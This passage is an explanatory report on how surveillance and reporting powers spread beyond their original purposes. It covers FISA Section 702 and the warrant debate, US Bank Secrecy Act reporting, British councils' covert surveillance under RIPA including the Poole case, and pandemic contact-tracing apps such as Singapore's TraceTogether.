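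Wiretaps and secret searches were also used mainly in drug investigations, and Section 702 could go the same way. For now, generally only the NSA and CIA may search the raw data collected for this purpose, while the FBI and other police agencies get only edited reports. The government told the court that extra limits on sharing evidence of crime would keep the certification from becoming "an instrument of ordinary crime control", but it is too early to tell whether they will.

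The vetting of travellers has spread in a similar way. In 2023 the court allowed the NSA to search Section 702 data for terrorist links among foreigners applying to come to the United States. The 2024 Act required at least one agency's rules to allow such vetting for all foreign applicants. The NSA's rules already did, but the agency cited the intent of Congress when it asked to screen for drug trafficking too, and the court agreed. The NSA now says the wider screening helps it find links to "a myriad of transnational criminal activity", which it passes to the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and police agencies. These searches don't appear in the counts of U.S. person queries, because the people searched for are foreigners.

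The Act also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance. In 2022 the court had ruled that the legal definition of these companies did not cover one provider, which the government has not named. Congress responded by adding any service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities, but critics objected that the definition could still cover a great many businesses. The Justice Department promised in letters to Congress to use the new definition only for the type of company in the 2022 case, and it has told PCLOB that it is keeping the promise. Because the Act does not contain this limit, a later Attorney General could drop it without a vote in Congress.

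Use of the programme has grown as well. The number of foreign targets rose by 30% in two years. Sensitive queries, which are searches for political, religious or media organisations or prominent people in them, rose from 227 to 839. These searches need approval from an FBI lawyer or, for politicians and journalists, from the FBI's deputy director. The FBI attributed the rise to operational need and to agents' growing familiarity with the rules, but hadn't formally studied it. Some of these searches may protect people whom foreign hackers have targeted, and auditors have found few violations, but the increase still deserves an explanation because such searches caused several of the earlier scandals. Protection has also weakened slightly, as the FBI stopped requiring advance approval for searches concerning academics after Congress left them out of the Act.

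Searches made only for evidence of a crime rose from 113 to 1,081 in 2025, but all of these were to meet legal duties to produce evidence, often for defendants. These searches may account for up to half of that year's rise in FBI queries.

Some changes limited collection rather than expanding it. Until 2017, the NSA collected messages that mentioned a target, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. The 2024 Act removed a provision that would have let it start again.

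Adding targets or running more searches under the same rules is heavier use, not function creep. The drug certification is a new purpose, but Congress explicitly wrote it into the law. The provider definition is a less clear case, because the Justice Department called it "a technical amendment" but its text covers much more than the gap it was meant to fill.

### Should a search for an American require a warrant?

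Opponents of a warrant requirement argue that a search adds nothing to what the government has already lawfully collected. They also point out that agents often search at the start of an inquiry, to find out whether a tip is worth pursuing, before they have the evidence a judge would want. PCLOB's staff describe a 2023 case in which such searches helped the FBI disrupt a potentially imminent attack on American infrastructure less than a month after first identifying the suspect. The FBI may also want to search for information about a victim, such as a hospital whose network foreign hackers have broken into, but it has no probable cause against the victim to support a warrant.

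Supporters of a warrant requirement reply that the FBI would need a court order to target an American directly, and that it should not be able to avoid this requirement because the same messages are in a foreigner's mailbox. They can also point to 278,000 improper searches as evidence against letting the FBI supervise itself. In April 2024, a warrant amendment failed in the House on a 212–212 tie.

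The 2025 figures weaken the practical case against a warrant. ODNI counted 786 FBI search terms used mainly to protect the American concerned, and Congress could exempt those along with emergencies. Another 3,934 concerned targets or subjects of FBI investigations. The FBI may already have enough evidence for a warrant in some of those cases, though it can open an investigation with less. The argument about early leads is strongest for the remaining 2,700 or so terms. A few thousand applications a year would be a lot of work for a small court, but far less than the 119,383 search terms of 2022 would have required.

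The courts have not settled whether the government needs a warrant to search the data for Americans. Three federal appeals courts have held that it needs no warrant to collect Americans' messages incidentally. One of them, in New York, ruled in 2019 that searching the messages afterwards raises a separate constitutional question. The case concerned Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn resident who had pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists, and the appeals court sent it back to the trial court. In a decision published in January 2025, the trial judge held that the FBI's warrantless searches for information about him had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. But she allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. Her ruling does not bind the surveillance court, which has continued to approve rules that require no warrant, most recently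 in published orders from 2025.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that a warrant requirement would protect only U.S. persons, so the agencies could still search for anyone else without a warrant.

### The law lapsed but the collection continued

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Congress postponed the date to 12 June but could not agree on a renewal. *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a months-long standoff over privacy and the future of the nation's top spy office. The House voted down an extension on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC had pointed out that this would be the first lapse since 2008.

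The agencies went on collecting because, under a transition clause, any order in force when the law expires remains valid until its own end date. The surveillance court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, which gives the agencies until March 2027 to keep collecting. Providers must still comply and are still protected from lawsuits. The court dealt with a similar gap in 2008, when Yahoo refused to obey an order after the law that preceded Section 702 had expired. It ruled that the order was still valid.

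If Congress does nothing before March, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). In 2025 the agencies had 606 targets under such individual orders, compared with 349,823 under Section 702. But the surveillance might continue anyway, because two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

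The government has a strong case that losing the programme would harm US intelligence. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing contained NSA information from Section 702. That figure measures how much officials use the data, but not how much they could have learned in other ways.

Supporters now hope to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has openly described this plan (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wants to act before the new Congress takes office in January because he expects it to pass "a very different 702". More than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose the plan, arguing that such a large power needs its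 own debate and vote. On 18 November negotiators from the two chambers had not decided whether to include Section 702 in the defence bill, and the question was still open in early December.

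## How did bank reporting rules widen their purpose?

US agencies also don't need a warrant to search a much larger collection of information about Americans, the reports that banks and other businesses must file under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Agencies searched these reports more than 63.9 million times in the year to September 2025. The Act's purposes were broad from the start, so it has grown mostly in who must report, what they report and who may read the reports. Unusually, the system has also shrunk in places since 2025.

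### Was the 1970 Act ever narrow?

In the late 1960s, American investigators had trouble tracing money. Some large banks had stopped photocopying their customers' cheques, and banks in Switzerland and elsewhere kept their accounts secret. The House committee that considered the bill blamed secret accounts for tax evasion, securities fraud, organised crime and the black market in wartime Vietnam.

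The Act let the Treasury require banks to keep certain records and to report large cash transactions. In 1972 the Treasury set the threshold for these currency transaction reports at $10,000, where it has stayed despite decades of inflation. The reports and records were meant to be highly useful in "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings", which covers most of what a government investigates, so using them against drug dealers or tax cheats is not function creep. Earlier Treasury rules had already required much of the cash reporting for nearly 30 years.

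Congress did limit investigators to getting banks' records through "existing legal process", such as a subpoena. But this limit didn't apply to the reports that banks sent to the government, so it covered less of the system as reporting grew.

Banks, depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974, while acknowledging the "impressive sweep" of the powers it gave the Treasury. The Court did not decide whether cash reports violated customers' privacy, because none of the depositors who sued had claimed to make cash transactions above $10,000. Justice Lewis Powell added that significantly extending the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions for him.

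Powell then wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which made such questions much harder to raise. Mitch Miller had been convicted over an illegal whiskey distillery. Federal agents had used subpoenas to get his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, and neither bank told him. The Court held that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in these records, even if he had given the bank the information for a limited purpose. American bank customers therefore have no constitutional right to purpose limitation, and any such protection has to come from Congress.

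In 1978 Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which EPIC's *Right to Financial Privacy Act* describes as a response to *Miller*. The act generally requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, giving customers a chance to object in court. But it exempts the reports that banks must file under the Bank Secrecy Act.

### What Congress and the Treasury added

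In 1986 Congress made money laundering a federal crime in itself. It also made it a crime to split up cash transactions to avoid a report, which is called structuring, even if the money was earned honestly.

In 1992 Congress authorised the suspicious activity report in a law mostly about housing. Under rules that took effect in 1996, a bank must report a transaction it suspects of being linked to crime, and it may not tell the customer. Unlike a currency transaction report, which depends on an amount, a suspicious activity report depends on a bank employee's judgement of a customer and can describe the customer's behaviour at length. This change may have seemed smaller than it was, because banks were already sending criminal referral forms to the authorities and the new report could look like a tidier version of them. The change fits Koops's definition of function creep fairly well, although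 Congress voted for it.

Banks still had to file cash reports after suspicious activity reports began. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that the Treasury had made few cuts to cash reporting since then. The cash form has grown to 57 fields. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that runs the system, added some of them, including the customer's gender, because police said they would be useful in searches. About 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender field, but filers complete it on 77% of forms. One large bank told GAO that it starts collecting details at $500, in case several transactions in a day add up to more than $10,000.

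The clearest new purpose came in 2001, when the PATRIOT Act added intelligence work against international terrorism to the Bank Secrecy Act's purposes and gave intelligence agencies access to the reports. Until then, the Bank Secrecy Act had served investigations and proceedings, which normally concern a possible breach of law, whereas intelligence analysis doesn't require one. Congress made this change openly in response to the September 11 attacks. In 2020 it dropped the word "international", so the purpose now covers terrorism of any kind.

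In 2013 FinCEN brought most cryptocurrency exchanges under the Act by interpreting existing rules. Its guidance classified them as money transmitters, which already had to file reports. The FCC had brought broadband under CALEA in much the same way, but FinCEN's argument was easier to make because exchanges do transmit something that people use as money.

The last big addition was the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It required most small companies to tell FinCEN who really owned or controlled them. Earlier rules had mostly required financial businesses to report on their customers, but this one made millions of ordinary companies report on themselves, whether or not they had done anything unusual with their money.

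### Who searches the reports?

About 335,000 financial institutions and other businesses file reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives the main totals for the last four fiscal years, which end in September.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency transaction reports | 20.6m | 20.9m | 20.5m | 21.5m |
| Suspicious activity reports | 4.3m | 4.6m | 4.7m | 4.8m |
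| Reports of foreign bank accounts | 1.5m | 1.6m | 1.7m | 1.8m |

Staff at 464 federal, state and local agencies can search the reports through FinCEN's website. The agencies include police forces, financial regulators and national security agencies. Each agency signs an agreement on how it will use the data, but its staff don't need a court order to search it. Staff made 2.52 million searches through the website in 2025, up from the 2.3 million reported in FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

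The other 61.38 million searches took place on the systems of federal agencies that have their own access to the data. As of March 2023, nine agencies, including the FBI, had agreements to download it. FinCEN doesn't track what these agencies do with the downloaded reports, though they must keep logs. Many of the 63.9 million total searches were probably automated checks rather than decisions to look someone up. Even so, the controls are much looser than those on Section 702, where an FBI agent needs advance approval and a written reason to search for an American. Bank reports reveal less than private messages do, which justifies some of the difference but perhaps not all.

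Terrorism cases account for a small part of the use of bank reporting rules. Section 314(a) of the PATRIOT Act lets investigators ask thousands of financial institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a suspect. Of the 1,065 requests in 2025, 58 concerned terrorism and the rest money laundering. The section always covered both, so its use resembles that of the secret searches under Section 213. At the FBI, 15.1% of active international terrorism investigations had a link to a suspicious activity or cash report, compared with 47.6% of investigations in its organised drug crime programme. A separate programme for tracing international bank transfers is restricted to terrorism cases.

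The meaning of "terrorism" has also widened. The government now designates some drug cartels as foreign terrorist organisations, and FinCEN began a series of meetings with banks in July 2025 to support that policy. Since the Bank Secrecy Act allows bank reports to be used for intelligence work against terrorism, these designations probably let intelligence agencies use the reports against drug trafficking too, without an amendment to the Act.

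The reports still serve their older purposes. According to the IRS, 66.3% of the investigations its criminal branch opened in 2025 on people named in reports were tax cases, and 2.5% concerned narcotics.

### From drug money to weapons proliferation

Most other countries have similar rules, largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. In 1990, the FATF issued its first 40 recommendations to governments on how to fight it. The FATF extended them to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, to terrorist finance in 2001 and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. It later applied them to cryptocurrency firms.

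The FATF announced each of these steps, so they are poor examples of creep at the FATF itself. National parliaments, however, have limited freedom to refuse them. The FATF can't impose laws, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries whose controls have serious gaps, and foreign banks become warier of doing business there. A government can therefore present a new surveillance power as an FATF requirement, whether or not it is one.

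This has affected charities most. In 2001 the FATF described non-profit organisations as particularly vulnerable to abuse by terrorists, and it kept that description until 2016. Many banks came to see charities as a risk. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profits, two-thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks, such as delayed transfers. Some carried cash instead, which is harder for the authorities to trace.

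Some governments used laws against illicit finance on their critics, which makes these cases more serious than most American examples. In July 2020 Serbia's anti-money-laundering office used a power meant for suspected terrorist finance to ask banks for the account records of dozens of civil society groups and individuals, including investigative journalists. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law on the financing of weapons of mass destruction, but most of its articles dealt with other subjects. The law let the interior ministry suspend charity officials who were on trial for terrorism offences. The FATF acknowledged in 2021 that countries had misapplied its standards to non-profits, and in 2023 it revised its recommendation to discourage this.

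### How useful are the reports?

Most currency transaction reports are never opened. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's website to open about 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed from 2014 through 2023. This figure excludes agencies' internal systems, but including them makes little difference. In 2023, agencies opened fewer than 3% of those reports through either the website or their own systems. Even among reports filed in 2014, which had the most time to be useful, only 7.6% had been opened by 2023.

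These figures measure use imperfectly. Downloading 5,000 reports at once counts as accessing all of them, even if the agent reads none. Reading a report's summary in the search results is not recorded as access.

Police reply that a searchable database, like a phone book, can be valuable even if most of its entries go unread. An estimated 96% of agencies with direct access had used cash reports in the three years to January 2024, and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Officials also argue that the reports work partly by changing how criminals behave. Criminals split up their deposits to avoid a report, which is known as structuring, and banks notice and file a suspicious activity report instead. Banks reported more than 900,000 cases of structuring a year from 2019 through 2023.

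This is a good argument for some cash reporting, but it doesn't show that the government needs 21.5 million reports a year. In the same survey, about 64% of agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead with similar efficiency. According to the IRS, 89.3% of the criminal investigations it opened in 2025 because of a report began with a suspicious activity report, and 9.2% began with a cash report. Businesses file more than four times as many cash reports as suspicious activity reports, so a suspicious activity report was roughly 40 times as likely to start an investigation.

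In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Nicholas Anthony (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute criticizes the whole system more harshly, comparing the year's filings with the small number of investigations that began with them. This comparison understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators mostly use them to advance existing cases, and few agencies other than the IRS record how their cases began. In 88.6% of the investigations the IRS opened in 2025, the main suspect had a report on file. But this figure may overstate the reports' usefulness, since many people who handle a lot of cash will have one on file whether or not it helps an investigation.

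The evidence on results is poor for a system of this age and cost. In FinCEN's 2025 user survey, 91% of respondents considered the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit what can be concluded from the survey. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) had already called for more reliable surveys and better information on what federal efforts achieve. This makes it hard to tell which of the additions since 1970 were worth making.

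### Where bank reporting has shrunk

The government's first notable retreat was on structuring. Because splitting up deposits was itself a crime, the IRS could seize the money without showing that it came from another crime. In 2013 it took nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa, and never charged her with a crime. After press coverage in 2014, the IRS said it would generally stop such seizures when the money came from a legal source. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters reported that the money appeared to come from a legal source in about nine in ten of the cases it had sampled. Congress wrote the limit into law in 2019, though only for the IRS. Structuring is still a crime, and banks still report it.

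The ownership register shrank much more. Companies began reporting in January 2024 amid lawsuits and opposition from business groups. Federal police agencies were already asking for the data, according to Accounting Today's *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information*. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners, which released more than 99% of the businesses previously required to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). GAO urged the Treasury to look for ways to address the resulting gap in information about shell companies, but the Treasury refused.

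The exemption became permanent in August 2026. FinCEN also promised to delete the data Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. A later government could quickly reverse the exemption, but it would have to collect the deleted data again.

The cut may not last. On 27 October, 21 attorneys general sued, arguing that FinCEN had rewritten a law that only Congress could change. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) says the deletion is due by February 2027 and could destroy evidence of unsolved crimes. The states have asked the court to stop the deletion, but Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) warns that it may already have begun.

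Several planned expansions have also failed this year. In March a federal court in Texas struck down a rule on reporting home sales, though *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* (Vetri and Stapp, 2026) describes a disagreement among courts. In October FinCEN dropped two proposed rules, one on cryptocurrency mixers, which obscure where coins came from, and one on wallets that people control themselves. *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware* (Pape, 2026) attributes this to the administration's deregulatory agenda. In November FinCEN withdrew a 2020 plan to collect details on much smaller cross-border payments (Law360, *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*).

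The government has justified these cuts mainly by the burden on business rather than by privacy, and it has kept or added reporting that serves its own priorities. An order aimed at the southwest border requires cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN renewed the order in September but reduced the area it covers (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). In August it also renewed an order for Minnesota, aimed at benefit fraud. Banks may still have to find out who owns the companies they serve, even though the government no longer wants most of those companies to report their owners directly. FinCEN is preparing a new rule on that duty (Sanneh, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*, 2026).

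The Treasury can often widen or narrow reporting without a vote in Congress, because the 1970 Act left most of the details to it. The Supreme Court noted in 1974 that the Act would have penalised nobody if the Treasury had issued no rules. The states' lawsuit will test how far the Treasury's freedom extends when Congress has spelled out who must report.

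## Why did British councils use investigatory powers against minor offenders, and what changed?

British local councils collect rubbish, manage school admissions and enforce rules on trading, housing and litter. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) let them watch people covertly if one of their own managers approved. By the late 2000s councils were doing this thousands of times a year, sometimes to catch people who hadn't cleaned up after their dogs. The government and Parliament tightened the rules in 2012, and councils now carry out a few hundred operations a year, though the new rules explain only part of the fall.

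### What the 2000 Act allowed

Councils could carry out directed surveillance, which means covertly watching people for a specific investigation in a way likely to reveal private information, such as noting who comes and goes at a house. They could obtain communications data, which is information about a call or message other than its content, such as the name and address behind a phone number. They could also use informants and undercover officers, but they could not tap phones.

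Before a council could carry out directed surveillance, a manager had to believe that it was proportionate and that it was necessary to prevent or detect crime, however minor, or to prevent disorder. The manager did not have to be very senior or independent of the investigation's aims, and no court had to approve the surveillance.

Councils could use directed surveillance from the start, but they gained access to communications data later. The Act at first gave that access to the police, the intelligence agencies, customs and the tax authorities, and let ministers add other bodies by order. In 2002 the government withdrew a proposal to add councils and many others after an outcry. Parliament approved a narrower version the next year. By 2009, a consultation paper devoted about 35 pages to the authorities that held powers under the Act (Home Office, *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act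 2000*). The Register (2012) lists the Post Office, the BBC, the Environment Agency and health authorities among the bodies that could carry out surveillance.

According to *Part 2* of the official notes to the 2012 reform, the government designed RIPA to regulate investigatory powers and to satisfy European human rights law, which the Human Rights Act 1998 had brought into British law. Public bodies that watched people in secret now needed a clear legal basis for doing so. Some of the operations that councils recorded under RIPA were therefore probably of a kind they had carried out before without having to complete a form. The press often described RIPA as an anti-terrorism law, as in HuffPost UK's *Local Councils Abusing Anti-Terrorism Powers For Lesser Crimes*, which makes the councils' conduct look more clearly like function creep than the Act's origin suggests.

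The Act's text also allowed councils to use its powers against minor offences, much as Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act allowed searches in drug cases. Adding councils to the list of bodies that could obtain communications data is a better candidate for function creep, because it gave an existing power to new users. But that change was not imperceptible, since it followed the row of 2002.

### The Poole case

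In January 2008 Jenny Paton applied for a place for one of her three children at an oversubscribed school in Poole, on the south coast of England. To qualify, the child had to be living in the school's catchment area on 11 January. Paton and her partner owned two properties in the town, one inside the area and one outside. Two callers told the council that the family did not live at the property inside the area, and one said that Paton had boasted about the deception. The council asked her for documents, but these did not settle where the family lived.

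According to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010), the council's head of children's services applied to put the family under surveillance on 8 February, the day of the second call, and its head of legal services approved the request. The form described the address as fraudulent, although the surveillance was meant to establish whether it was. It also gave national security as one of the grounds, perhaps because nobody had deleted the wording from a Home Office template.

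For three weeks an education officer visited both properties every day, usually driving past to look for the family's car. Sometimes the officer parked to see who got in or out, and once followed Paton and some of the children along ten roads to a school. The officer had permission to use a camera but didn't. The car was almost always at the property outside the catchment area, so the officer concluded that the family lived there.

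The council nevertheless decided that the family had probably been living inside the area on 11 January, and offered the child a place. The surveillance could have provided little evidence about this, because it began a month after that date. The parents learned at a meeting on 18 March that the council had been watching them.

All five members of the family complained to the tribunal that hears complaints about covert surveillance, and it ruled in their favour in July 2010. It found that the council had been checking an address rather than detecting a crime. The council had named no offence on the form and had not shown that giving a false address would have been fraud. The tribunal also found the surveillance disproportionate, because the council had not considered whether the children, aged between 3 and 10, needed to be targets.

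The council's internal check had involved some real scrutiny. The head of legal services had asked a colleague who specialised in education law whether the family might be committing an offence, and both thought a prosecution was possible. But they worked for the council, which wanted to protect its admissions system, and they missed problems that an outsider might have noticed, such as the date.

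According to the Law Gazette, this was the tribunal's first published ruling on a council's use of these surveillance powers. The council apologised, and had already decided to stop using surveillance in school admissions. However, the tribunal ruled only on the facts of this case. UK Human Rights Blog's *Spying on school parents was unlawful and breach of human rights* (2010) warned that other councils might still be able to spy on families for similar reasons.

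### How often did councils use surveillance?

The best-known figures from before the reform come from Big Brother Watch, a group that campaigns against surveillance. Its 2010 report counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils over two years (Statewatch, *The Grim RIPA*). That averaged more than eleven a day nationally, but only about one a month for each council. Newcastle carried out the most, with 231. The group's second count, published in 2012 and based on freedom of information requests, was 9,607 operations by 345 councils between 2008 and 2011.

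The offences attracted more attention than the number of operations. In the second survey, 26 councils had used the Act against dog fouling and seven against breaches of the smoking ban, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Big Brother Watch demands greater transparency on use of RIPA powers*. Others had investigated fly-tipping (illegal dumping of rubbish) or checked whether their own staff were falsely claiming sick pay. These figures count councils rather than operations, so they don't show what share of the 9,607 operations involved minor offences.

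Just under 4.5% of the operations in the 2010 report led to a prosecution, according to Index on Censorship's *Newcastle ruled the worst council for surveillance*. This is a low rate for a power that councils could use only to deal with crime or disorder. Some of the other operations may still have been useful, by clearing a suspect or leading to a fine without a trial.

Communications data seems to have been less of a problem. Sir Paul Kennedy, then the commissioner overseeing its use, reported that 131 councils had used it, typically to investigate rogue traders, counterfeiters and people cheating the taxpayer. Housing benefit investigators used it occasionally. Local Government Lawyer's *Report praises council use of communications data for investigations* summarises his finding that councils were not using it against trivial offences such as littering.

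The surveillance commissioner at the time defended the dog-fouling operations. In a speech quoted in a reader's comment on UK Human Rights Blog's *Snooping councils, phone hacking, CCTV… time to reform surveillance laws?* (2011), he said that dog mess can cause blindness in children, and suspected that a well-informed person would approve of covert surveillance to keep it out of playgrounds. He was right that a small penalty doesn't always mean a small harm, but the same reasoning could justify covert surveillance for almost any rule that protects health, so it sets little limit on the power.

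### The 2012 reform

The Labour government admitted in 2009 that some public bodies had "clearly misused" the Act, and began a consultation on changing it (Out-Law, *Council use of RIPA needs to be reined in, says Government*). The coalition government that took office in 2010 promised to ban councils from using the powers unless a magistrate approved and the aim was to stop serious crime. Home Office (2012) guidance gives dog fouling and school catchment areas as examples of the low-level cases in which the government wanted to stop councils using the powers.

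Two changes took effect on 1 November 2012. The Protection of Freedoms Act required councils to get a magistrate's approval for all three techniques. A separate order, described in the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2012), limited councils' use of directed surveillance to crimes with a maximum sentence of at least six months in prison. Councils could no longer use it solely to prevent disorder. The order made an exception for sales of alcohol and tobacco to children, where covert observation often provides important evidence.

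The seriousness test rules out dog fouling and littering, which carry only fines. But it is not very demanding, because it depends on the maximum sentence rather than the likely one. Fraud carries up to ten years in prison. If a false address on a school form counts as fraud, a case like Poole's would pass the test, and the magistrate would have to decide whether following the children was necessary.

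The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and regulations made under it changed the system again, but only for communications data. Since 2019, specialist independent officials rather than magistrates have approved councils' requests. The same officials approve most police requests, so the police now also face an outside check on this power. Councils can get more revealing data, such as who called whom, only for more serious crimes, and they can't get records of the internet services a person has used. An amending act of 2024 left this arrangement in place. Directed surveillance remains under the 2000 Act, and councils still need a magistrate's approval for it.

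### Did the reform cause the fall?

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which now oversees these powers, collects figures from the authorities that use them. The table is based on IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

| Council authorisations | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
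| Directed surveillance | 309 | 327 | 156 | 159 | 225 | 220 | 206 |
| Communications data | – | – | 212 | 237 | 258 | 291 | 418 |

Big Brother Watch's first count averages about 4,300 operations a year, so directed surveillance by councils appears to have fallen by about 95%. The two sources may have counted slightly differently, but the drop is too large for that to explain much of it.

It is harder to say how much of the fall the reform caused. Police surveillance also fell steeply, although the 2012 rules didn't apply to the police. IPCO estimated that police and other law enforcement agencies made 5,989 authorisations in 2017, compared with 20,000 a year a decade earlier. If council authorisations had fallen from 4,300 at the same rate, there would have been about 1,300 in 2017, but the estimate was 310. This crude comparison suggests that councils would have cut back a good deal without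 the reform, and that something specific to them made the fall much steeper.

The reform is the obvious explanation for the fall, but there are other possible causes. In its report on 2017, IPCO also mentioned budget constraints and closer work with local police. Between 2014 and 2016, central government took over housing benefit fraud investigations from councils, which removed one of the councils' main reasons for watching people. The fall may also have begun before November 2012. Big Brother Watch's second count averages about 3,200 operations a year, compared with 4,300 in the first, though a different number of councils replied. Bad publicity and the Poole ruling could have had some effect by then.

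By 2017, the commissioner was worried that the public might soon complain about authorities failing to use surveillance when they should. Councils' authorisations for communications data nearly doubled, from 212 in 2020 to 418 in 2024. An independent approver can turn down weak requests, but this doesn't limit the number of good ones. Councils still account for only about 0.1% of the national total, which was 345,567 in 2024 and 346,998 in 2025 (EconoTimes, *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears*, 2026).

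The official figures also leave out unauthorised surveillance. In 2023 officers from Hart District Council, in southern England, secretly watched a couple's home at night and at dawn. The couple ran a pig farm and were in a dispute with the council over living in a log cabin on the site. Eichler (2026), in *Tribunal rules secret surveillance of pig farm was unlawful*, reports that a tribunal ruled the surveillance unlawful and ordered the council to destroy what it had gathered, but found no bad faith. The council accepted that it had not properly authorised the surveillance and said it had updated its policy. Nobody knows how common such cases are. The reform may encourage some of them, because councils can no longer get authorisation to watch someone over a minor breach.

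The reform's effect on the kinds of cases in which councils use covert surveillance is clearer than its effect on the number of cases. The 2000 Act had given this power to bodies that spend much of their time on minor offences, let their own managers approve its use, and set no minimum seriousness for the offence. Councils could therefore authorise covert surveillance for dog fouling themselves until 2012, when the reform barred even magistrates from approving it.

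## What became of pandemic contact-tracing and health-code data?

British councils used a law that had allowed surveillance for minor offences from the start, but contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic often came with a promise of narrower use. The governments of Singapore and Western Australia said the data would be used only to trace infections, but police in both places later obtained some of it lawfully. German police obtained similar data unlawfully, and Chinese officials used a health app to stop bank customers from protesting. Israel did the reverse, using a counterterrorism system to trace infections.

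### Two ways to trace contacts

Most contact-tracing apps used Bluetooth, the short-range radio in a phone. Each phone broadcast a code that changed regularly, and recorded the codes of nearby phones. The designs differed in who could connect a code to a person.

Singapore's TraceTogether, launched in March 2020, was centralised:

1. A government server issued each phone's codes and could translate them back.
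2. The phone stored the codes it picked up, in encrypted form, for 25 days.
3. If the user tested positive, the list went to the health ministry.
4. The ministry decrypted each code, looked up the owner's phone number and got in touch, as *Another Look at Privacy-Preserving Automated Contact Tracing* (2020) describes.

A group of mostly European researchers, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, proposed to do the matching on people's phones instead. Apple and Google built a similar system into their phone software. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* (2020) sets out the steps:

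1. Each phone generates a random key every day and derives its codes from that key.
2. If the user tests positive and agrees, the phone uploads its own keys for up to 14 days. It does not upload the codes it picked up from others.
3. A server sends these keys to every participating phone.
4. Each phone works out the 144 codes that belong to each key and checks whether it has picked up any of them. If it has, it can warn its owner.

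The table shows what an authority could learn from each system.

| | TraceTogether | Apple and Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who was near an infected user | Yes, after the upload | No |
| Who was near any other user | Only with that user's phone or token | No names, only random codes on the phone |
| Who broadcast a code that a Bluetooth receiver picked up | Yes, with the server's keys | No name, but the codes an infected user sent in one day can be linked |
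| Where users had been | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The Apple and Google system did give the health authority a little more information. When it warned someone, it shared the day, length and signal strength of the contact, according to Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020).

Troncoso and colleagues argued that a court or government could not force a central server to hand over data it never had. This is a stronger protection than a promise about how data will be used. However, they acknowledged that a centralised system hides when and how often a user met an infected person, which makes it harder for technically skilled users to work out who that person was. The choice between designs therefore depended partly on whether people trusted the state more than other users.

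Many governments also relied on check-in apps, which recorded who had visited a restaurant or shop and when. These records would be useful to police looking for witnesses.

### Police access in Singapore and Western Australia

In *TraceTogether Programme*, Balakrishnan (2020), the minister in charge of TraceTogether, told Singapore's parliament on 5 June 2020 that the data "is only used for contact tracing". He was wrong about the law, because the Criminal Procedure Code let the police order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation, and nothing exempted TraceTogether.

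Mothership (2021), a Singaporean news site, reconstructed what happened next from statements in parliament. In late October, a member of the public asked Balakrishnan whether he was sure the Code didn't apply, even to a murder. His staff checked and told him that it did apply, and that the police had already used it once to request the data. Ministers spent November discussing whether to create an exemption.

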